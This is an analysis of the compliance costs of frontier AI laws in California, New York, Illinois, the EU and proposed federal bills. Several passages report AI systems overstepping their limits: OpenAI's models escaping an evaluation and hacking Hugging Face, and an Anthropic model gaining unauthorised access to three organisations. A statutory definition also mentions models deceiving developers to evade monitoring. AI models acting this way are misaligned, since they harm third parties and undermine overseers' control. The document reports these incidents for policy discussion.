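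| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

(The published shares include compliance in the denominator. Without it, the top one would be 1.36%.)

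From the smallest model to the largest, investment rises about 33-fold but compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. Fitting the formula to those two rows gives an F of about €0.8 million and a v of about 0.03%, so nearly all the cost is fixed. The Future Society called the costs negligible, and its figures support that for every model size. They also show that, relative to investment, the burden on the smallest model is about 19 times the burden on the largest. Both conclusions follow from the same estimate, so anyone who cites it for one has to accept the other. But the estimate is not a measurement. Compliance cost grows slowly in the table because the analysts assumed that evaluation would take only a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

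### Testing the assumptions

Compliance is the smaller source of doubt in these shares. The larger one is K.

The Future Society counted the full price of the chips used to train a model as part of that model's cost. For GPT-4, that meant 25,000 processors at about $12,500 each, plus networking and other hardware. It did not subtract what the hardware was still worth after training. It argued that raising this capital is the real obstacle for a developer, and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough to rent. The method is reasonable for judging whether a newcomer could afford to enter the market, but it overstates the cost of a single model because the owner can reuse the chips.

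Training cost estimates that count only chip use are far lower than those in the table. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts a 10^25 FLOP model at tens of millions of euros, compared with the table's €234 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for GPT-4's training run, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. With these prices and the same compliance costs, the compliance share would be 2.7% for GPT-4 and 1.5% at 10^26 FLOP. Both shares are small, but the share at 10^26 FLOP is about 20 times the published 0.07%.

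The analysts also assumed labour costs of €41 million for every model size, which is half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. That is 2% of investment at 10^26 FLOP but 68% at 10^24. A small company building a model a twentieth the size of GPT-4 would not spend half as much on staff as OpenAI did. Without the labour, the smallest model costs €19 million, and compliance rises from 1.34% to 4.3% of investment.

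Suppose a developer builds the 10^24 FLOP model for €5 million. If compliance still costs €0.82 million, it equals about 16% of the development cost. Paying its own staff half what they would earn in San Francisco would lower that only to about 12%, because most of the remaining compliance cost is documentation, procedures and outside fees.

A training budget of €5 million is realistic. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which works out to just over 10^24 FLOP. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million, based on renting 1,024 chips for 56 days at $2 per chip per hour. It also cites $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a larger Chinese model.

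These low figures understate the cost because they leave out salaries and most of the experiments that led to the final run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts all the chip time for the Olmo 3 family, which also includes a smaller model. Development, including failed runs and trial versions, took 82% of the 8.34 million hours. At the same $2 an hour, the total would be $16.7 million, excluding salaries and the separate computing that generated training data. The paper also cites an estimate that final training runs account for 10 to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies.

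The next table applies the same €0.82 million to five ways of counting K for roughly the same amount of final training compute. It converts dollars at about $1.08 to the euro, the rate used in the original estimate.

| What K includes | K | Compliance as a share of K |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased chips and €41 million of labour | €61 million | 1.4% |
| Purchased chips, no labour | €19 million | 4.3% |
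| Rented chips for all Olmo 3 development | €15 million | 5.3% |
| The hypothetical lean developer | €5 million | 16% |
| Rented chips for one final Olmo 3 run | €2.5 million | 32% |

No single row is right for every purpose, but an estimator should use the same one for every developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a project spends while leaving out open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. Leaving out the safety work keeps a developer that spent more on safety from appearing to have a lighter regulatory burden as a result.

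C has no published budget, so its K has to be estimated from the price of computing. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) shows how to do this for small models. An older Nvidia chip that rents for $1.50 an hour can perform 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, of which training typically uses 40%. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP costs about $3.4 million, and C's model, at 5 × 10^24, would cost about $17 million. If C faced the Article 28b duties, compliance would cost around €0.9 million, or roughly 6% of the cost of the training run.

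The conclusion that compliance is cheap therefore still holds for models at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even if K is a twentieth of what The Future Society assumed. It is much weaker at 10^24, the level at which The Future Society "confidently" recommended stricter duties. The Future Society also assumed that every affected company already had a safety-testing operation for the five extra staff to join. That was plausible for OpenAI or Google in 2023, but a lean developer without such a team would have to build one, and its F would be well above €0.8 million.

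### Asking language models to estimate the hours

Official estimates of regulatory burden often come from a few interviews and an analyst's judgment. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours a company would need to follow three sets of rules. Two came from California's privacy regulations and covered risk assessments and automated decisions. The third was a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to make developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter.

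Claude and Grok estimated that the risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. At the state's average wage of $56.40 an hour, that raises the cost per company from about $6,800 to between $23,000 and $33,000. Rinehart concluded that officials probably underestimate these costs.

The models' estimates were less consistent for the first year than for later years. ChatGPT's first-year range for the risk assessments was 90 to 250 hours, which includes the official figure, and its range for automated decisions mostly fell below the official one. For later years, all the models' estimates were higher than California's.

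The reporting rule is the closest of the three to frontier AI law, but its comparison is flawed. The bureau expected a total of 5,000 hours a year from "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divided that total by 15 to get 333 hours each, then compared the result with 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. But 15 was the maximum number of companies. With five, the official figure would be 1,000 hours each, and Claude's answer would be only slightly higher.

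Asking models for estimates can turn up tasks that an official forgot, and the spread between their answers gives some idea of the uncertainty. It cannot show what companies spend, because the answers aren't based on observing any company do the work. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same public writing about regulation. The hour estimates also don't separate new work from work already under way. Rinehart calls all the estimates, including the official ones, "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a gut check, which seems about right.

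### Estimates for frontier laws

Three months later, Rinehart (2025) applied the method to a frontier law in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Language models that read the draft RAISE Act estimated that a developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The article opposes the bill, but these estimates do little to support an objection based on cost. At $100 an hour, roughly the wage California's economists used for lawyers, 2,810 hours would cost about $280,000. The draft applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so compliance would cost about 0.3% of that minimum. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate in his earlier article, it would cost 1.1%.

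These figures count hours but leave out the fees for the regular outside audits that the draft also required, along with any computing used for tests. But the draft's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that most AI companies would have to change little, and if so, they would spend many of those hours even without the law. The legislature has since amended the act, so the estimate does not describe the law that New York will enforce.

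A more recent figure comes from an actual investigation into a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens in the investigation and that OpenAI paid for them. The Future Society had allowed about €100,000 for all outside evaluation of a 10^24 FLOP model and €410,000 at 10^26. Investigating a serious incident takes more work than a routine evaluation, and tokens from its own model cost a developer less than the list price. Still, the tokens alone were worth nearly as much as the larger allowance, without counting the investigators' pay. Estimates based only on staff time are likely to miss a growing part of the cost.

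AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work of evaluating models, watching for incidents and drafting reports. Most of the cost of that work is in F, so the savings would matter most to small developers. They suggest that legislators could write laws that take effect only once AI can do the required work below a set cost. The METR figure is a reason for some caution, since automated investigations also cost money.

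### Common errors

Anyone reading a cost figure in testimony or a news report can check it for these mistakes:

- Applying figures for high-risk applications to model developers. The EU regulates uses such as hiring software separately from general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) nevertheless gives costs of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for "AI systems and models" alike, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both numbers. The 17% comes from a 2021 estimate for high-risk systems, and assumes a firm that did none of the required work already. The Future Society was not immune, since it took most of its €360,000 for documentation and procedures from an EU study of high-risk applications.

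- Assuming that cost is proportional to size. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, costed the same rules for one imaginary provider of high-risk applications with €23.2 million in revenue. Taking a fixed percentage of the value of its AI business gave €4.0 million, or 17.3% of revenue. Pricing the software and the actual tasks gave €0.3 million, or 1.3%. The percentage method also sets F to zero, so it cannot detect a disadvantage for small firms.

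- Treating the first year as typical. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article about the code for model developers, cites a German estimate of $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. Over five years that is $1.1 million, but someone who multiplied the starting cost by five would get $3 million.

- Charging a company-wide duty to every model. A developer needs only one incident-reporting procedure, however many models it releases. A that releases five models a year can spread the cost over all of them, and B has only one to charge it to.

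- Quoting a draft after the law has changed. The draft RAISE Act had penalties of 5 to 15% of a model's computing cost, or $5 million to $15 million for a $100 million model. The enacted caps are lower and do not grow with the model.

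## Transparency duties

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois consist mainly of transparency duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois gives large developers another year before they need a safety framework or an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

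### Who has to do what

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risks from using models internally | None | Send the state a summary, normally every quarter |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Same |
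| Whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | No retaliation | No retaliation, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Registration (New York, Illinois) | None | File ownership and contact details; pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Outside audit (Illinois) | None | Yearly from 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover. For example, a large developer must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer chooses how to address each topic but must then follow its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

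The basic model report is much shorter. B, the invented entrant, would have to give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. This would fit on one page. A, the incumbent, must also include its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Either company can put all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model to describe how they tested it.

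B must report a serious incident, but California and New York set fines only for large developers, so B faces no civil penalty under either law if it fails to report. B still faces some legal risk in California, where safety staff can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliating against them.

### What the laws added to existing practice

Leading developers wrote safety frameworks well before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. SB 53 turned the promises in these documents into legal obligations and required large developers to cover topics a voluntary policy might have left out.

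Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to say how it would comply with the California law. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and the company's response to incidents. Anthropic wrote it as a new document and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI now has a similar pair of documents, including a Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026.

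The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of that work was for Europe, so it cannot all be attributed to SB 53. The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

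The model report added little work for a company that already published system cards. The main changes are that the company must now publish a report for every new frontier model and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement that turns out to be wrong does not break this rule if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

The duties to report to the state are newer. Large developers must regularly assess and summarise the risks of using their models internally, for instance to write code or do research. Legislators had planned to make these assessments public but removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state now receives the summaries in confidence.

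California also added whistleblower protection, but only for employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics say such changes weakened the safeguards. Other employees can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

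### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its narrowness a mistake.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably explains the gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier draft was broader, but legislators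 narrowed some categories to incidents that had already caused harm. This made the duty cheaper to comply with, since a developer will rarely have anything to report, but it also reduced what the state could learn. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the state's act uses the same definition.

After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* instead says that OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law but wanted a federal law to take precedence.

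The nearest thing to enforcement so far is a state investigation of the hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that OpenAI broke SB 53 or any other law.

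Outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers have complied. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first official summary of them is due on 1 January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Regular inspections would address this objection but raise costs.

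California is considering heavier duties. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The costs below are for the laws as they stand.

### What the duties cost A and B

Most public statements about the burden are qualitative. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the bill's supporters called its requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They also wrote that smaller companies would have no burden, which is not quite true of B. Investors, however, told Brookings that even companies outside the law might have to spend money on it, because customers and buyers may come to expect similar documents. C could face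 this cost even though no American frontier law covers it.

The official figures cover the state's costs. California's Justice Department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate seems to assume that the department would handle incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services. California pays for its own oversight, but the estimate is still useful for estimating what New York and Illinois will charge, because they will divide their costs among the large developers.

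The hours in the next table are guesses at the extra work in one year, and rest on these assumptions:

- All three laws apply in full and begin together, except for the Illinois audit, which belongs with the cost of outside verification.
- A already has a voluntary framework, publishes system cards and has an incident team. B has none of these.
- A releases four new or substantially modified models during the year, and B releases two.
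- Neither company has a reportable incident or pays a fine.
- Staff cost $200 an hour, which is a salary of about $240,000 with overheads. Lawyers cost $800 an hour.

| Task | A: staff hours | A: lawyer hours | B: staff hours | B: lawyer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand and maintain the framework | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Check and record that staff follow it | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model reports | 240 | 120 | 40 | 10 |
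| Summaries of internal risks | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident procedures | 300 | 50 | 500 | 60 |
| Whistleblower duties | 300 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Review public statements about risk | 100 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Register in two states | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4,380 | 820 | 590 | 140 |

The work would cost A about $1.53 million and B about $230,000. A must also pay state fees. If New York and Illinois each spend $2 million a year and divide it equally among six large developers, A's share is $667,000, bringing its total to about $2.2 million. Six is within the range of five to eight companies that Brookings gives for California. Neither state has to divide the cost equally, and a company that had only just become large would pay less if shares were based on revenue.

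A's total cost is 0.04% of the $5 billion in revenue assumed earlier. B's is 1.2% of its revenue, or 0.05% of the $500 million a year it has been spending. If every task took three times as long, A would pay about 0.1% of its revenue and B about 3.5%. A's 5,200 hours are already well above the highest of Will Rinehart's estimates for the draft RAISE Act, though his estimates covered only one state.

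The cost would rise if B's revenue passed $500 million, because B would then need a framework. If B paid as much as A for it, that would be 0.4% of B's sales. B might pay more, since A is adapting an existing policy and B would have to start from scratch. B would also have to assess its models for catastrophic risk, and the cost would depend heavily on what testing it had promised.

#### Why the cost is not zero

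Lawyers account for over 40% of A's cost before fees and nearly half of B's. Much of this money pays for deciding what to publish. Developers may redact trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Someone who understands both the model and the law has to review each document.

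A large developer that publishes a framework also risks being fined for breaking it. If it promises to test every model for a month and then releases one after three weeks, any of the three states can fine it, and the exception for good-faith statements does not apply. A rival that promised only "appropriate testing" would be much harder to fine. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, which may be partly why the Future of Life Institute found frameworks without numerical thresholds. It may also explain why a company would keep a separate voluntary policy for its more ambitious plans.

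The cost could also change without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how detailed a framework should be as an open question. If regulators decide that a general description is not enough, the hours in the first two rows of the table will go up.

### Whether three state laws triple the cost

Opponents of state regulation argue that developers will have to satisfy different rules in every state. Adam Thierer warned Congress of a "patchwork of confusing and costly parochial AI policies" and counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). That count includes AI bills of every kind, so it is poor evidence about the cost of frontier laws, only three of which have passed.

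Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the Constitution bars states from burdening interstate commerce excessively, and that bills like those in California and New York risk imposing costs elsewhere that far outweigh the benefits at home. They wrote for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in the outcome. Their argument has less force against the laws that resulted, because California narrowed its bill three days after they published the paper on 2 September 2025, and New York rewrote its act the following March.

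The New York and California acts have become much more alike. New York's original act differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments copied most of California's language. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

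These are the main differences that remain:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

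A developer can handle most of these by following the strictest rule everywhere. It can write one incident procedure with a 72-hour deadline and protect whistleblowers in all its offices. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programs to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit.

Under the assumptions above, A would save about $690,000 a year if California's were the only law. Nearly all of that is fees, and only $24,000 is for registration work. Complying with all three laws therefore costs A roughly one and a half times as much as complying with California's alone, excluding the audit. B pays no fees and does not register, so its main extra cost is preparing to report faster.

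California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while the bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires that description to be "in detail". Morrison Foerster calls the two required frameworks identical, but because of this difference in wording, one that satisfies California's requirement might not satisfy New York's. The New York regulator could also use its rule-making power to ask for more, such as information about what happened after an incident.

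The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that the three states have effectively set a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. For the duties in this section, "national standard" is the more accurate description today, but a patchwork could develop if more states add their own requirements, as Illinois did with its audit and Newsom now wants to do in California. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a frontier company can't realistically avoid them.

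### Replacing state laws with a federal one

Congress could remove the duplication by passing a law that overrides the states' laws, known as *preemption*. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two attempts to preempt state AI laws have failed. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

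The current bills move away from that plan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December that none of the three major proposals before Congress (Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act) would override stronger state laws. If one passed in its present form, developers would have federal duties in addition to the state ones.

As a partial remedy, all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports, and a state agency must first designate the federal standard as equivalent. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. They would also have to keep publishing frameworks and model reports under state law, although they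 could probably use the same documents to meet similar federal requirements.

Full preemption would save A most of its $690,000 only if the federal government charged no fees of its own. It would save B very little. B could end up worse off if Congress set a lower revenue threshold than the states have, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did, because B would then need a framework sooner.

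## Prescriptive rules

Under the three state laws, a large developer chooses most of the commitments in its safety framework and then has to keep them. A prescriptive rule removes that choice. Suppose a law required B, the hypothetical entrant, to run specific tests for four weeks before releasing any model. B would not need experts to design a testing programme or lawyers to argue that it was adequate. But it would have to run every test on the list, including those for abilities its model clearly lacked, and change its procedures whenever the regulator changed the list.

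### Rules and principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules of this kind with high-level principles. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Most real requirements fall between the two, and one law can be specific about some duties and general about others.

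Prescriptive rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether the developer followed them. They also go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. One example in the paper is a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer that had found a safer method would have to pay for both. Principles adapt better to new technology but cost regulators more to enforce.

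For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and moving towards rules as regulators gain expertise. They say this advice assumes that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They accept that heavier use of rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

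The assumption about uncertainty is fairly safe for A, which can employ lawyers to interpret a vague duty and absorb the loss if they are wrong. It is doubtful for B, and more so for C if a law covers it. The paper's own reasoning therefore gives a legislator who cares about new entrants a reason to write more rules than the paper recommends.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is more principles-based than its reputation suggests. It tells developers to assess "systemic risks" and use "state-of-the-art" measures, and leaves the details for later. Technical standards would normally supply those details, but European standards bodies can take years to write standards (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). Instead, 13 independent experts led the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it in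 July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or in some other way.

| Duty | Who has it | Fixed in advance | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers | A standard form covering training, data, computing and energy use | Very little |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All providers | Minimum content | How to share it |
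| Copyright policy | All providers | Respecting machine-readable opt-outs; a contact for complaints | How to keep the model from reproducing protected work |
| Summary of training content | All providers | Publication | Very little |
| Safety and security framework | Systemic risk | Which risks to cover; risk thresholds chosen beforehand | Where to set the thresholds |
| Risk assessment | Systemic risk | When to do it and how to record it | Much of the testing method |
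| Safeguards and security | Systemic risk | They must be "state of the art" and protect unreleased weights | Which measures to use |
| Outside evaluation | Systemic risk | Required in most circumstances | Which qualified evaluator to hire |
| Reports to the regulator | Systemic risk | A model report around the time of release; reports of serious incidents | The argument and evidence |

Some open-source projects are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Under the Act's compute threshold, C has only the duties that apply to all providers, while A and B have all the duties in the table. The Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at any one time.

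The Code prescribes the paperwork but leaves the expensive decisions to companies. C can fill in the form without hiring an AI safety specialist, while B has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which safeguards count as state of the art and how to defend both decisions. Even so, the Code is more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies promised a risk framework but largely chose its contents.

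Following the Code does not settle every legal question either. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that signatories get no legal presumption that they comply with the Act. For example, it notes that the form requires only categories of training data sources, but some national bodies, including France's intellectual property institute, have considered asking for more detail. Courts will also decide whether a developer has infringed copyright, regardless of its policy. C therefore gets a clear list of tasks but still faces some legal risk after completing them.

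The list can also change, because the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these duties, must review the Code at least every two years. A new version might alter one line of the form, or it might require a different kind of security, which would cost developers far more.

### Who signed, and what small firms said

OpenAI and the French model developer Mistral were among the early signatories, and Google signed later. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

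The Commission says the Code adds no obligations. This is formally correct because signing is voluntary, but any precise reading of a phrase like "state of the art" adds detail that the Act lacks, so Meta's complaint has some merit. Although Meta refused to sign, it still has to demonstrate compliance in its own way, and Soder and Prović expect regulators to scrutinize companies that do this more closely. A company with Meta's legal department can afford this, while C would probably find it cheaper to sign a document it disliked.

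Small firms objected to the terms on which they could depart from the Code. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software developers, commented on the third draft in spring 2025. That draft required model evaluations to meet the standard of leading scientific journals or machine-learning conferences. A small company without the money or expertise could do something less demanding, but only after notifying the AI Office and negotiating an alternative. The group complained that the draft gave no examples of an acceptable alternative, that small firms lacked the lawyers for such a negotiation, and that case-by-case decisions would be unpredictable. It asked for templates, checklists, duties scaled to company size, and deadlines for the AI Office to reply.

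The firms that flexibility was supposed to help are complaining that there is too much of it. But their complaints concern the safety chapter, which does not affect C until its models reach the systemic-risk threshold. Few small companies train models that large today.

The final Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. The EU normally defines such a firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. C probably qualifies. The definition has no limit on spending, so B might qualify too, unless a larger company owns a substantial stake in it. A company that has put $1.5 billion into frontier AI could then ask for concessions meant for small businesses. These concessions would help an entrant, but a regulator worried about dangerous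 models should be reluctant to grant them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Models on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply, which slightly favours established companies with older models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, with $5 billion in revenue, that is $150 million. For B and C it is €15 million (about $16 million), roughly 80% of B's revenue and more than half of C's. The Act requires proportionate fines, so the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a missing form, but a small firm still has to plan for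 a much larger risk relative to its revenue than A does.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left these duties in place, so companies still had to prepare their model documentation. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk applications to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

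The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them, and that some requests were about safety and others about copyright and transparency. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office now expects a provider to have worked out which tier it is in, drafted its documents, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or met its three chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so it stands to gain if compliance is complicated, but it has also seen the requests directly.

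The safety requests followed the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, but legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. If companies can't tell when a detailed code applies, it gives them little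 more certainty than a vague one.

Staffing limits what the Commission can do with its powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each provider that received a request. Judging whether 30 companies' safeguards are state of the art takes far more experts than checking forms, so developers may wait longest for an answer on the parts of the Code that leave most to their discretion.

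### The SAFE AI Act draft

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a proposal before Congress, would rely much more on binding standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined it on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), developers would have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, much as the states already require, and would face civil penalties for violations.

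The draft's larger change is to require models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so the draft combines prescriptive rules with something close to licensing. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three main federal bills. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no binding federal safety standards.

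A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked for such standards in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories argued that transparency falls short without binding standards and that companies cannot be trusted to write their own. The summer's hacks support the first claim, since they happened even though leading developers had published frameworks. It is harder to say whether a government standard would have prevented them, because someone would have had to foresee the failure and write a rule for it.

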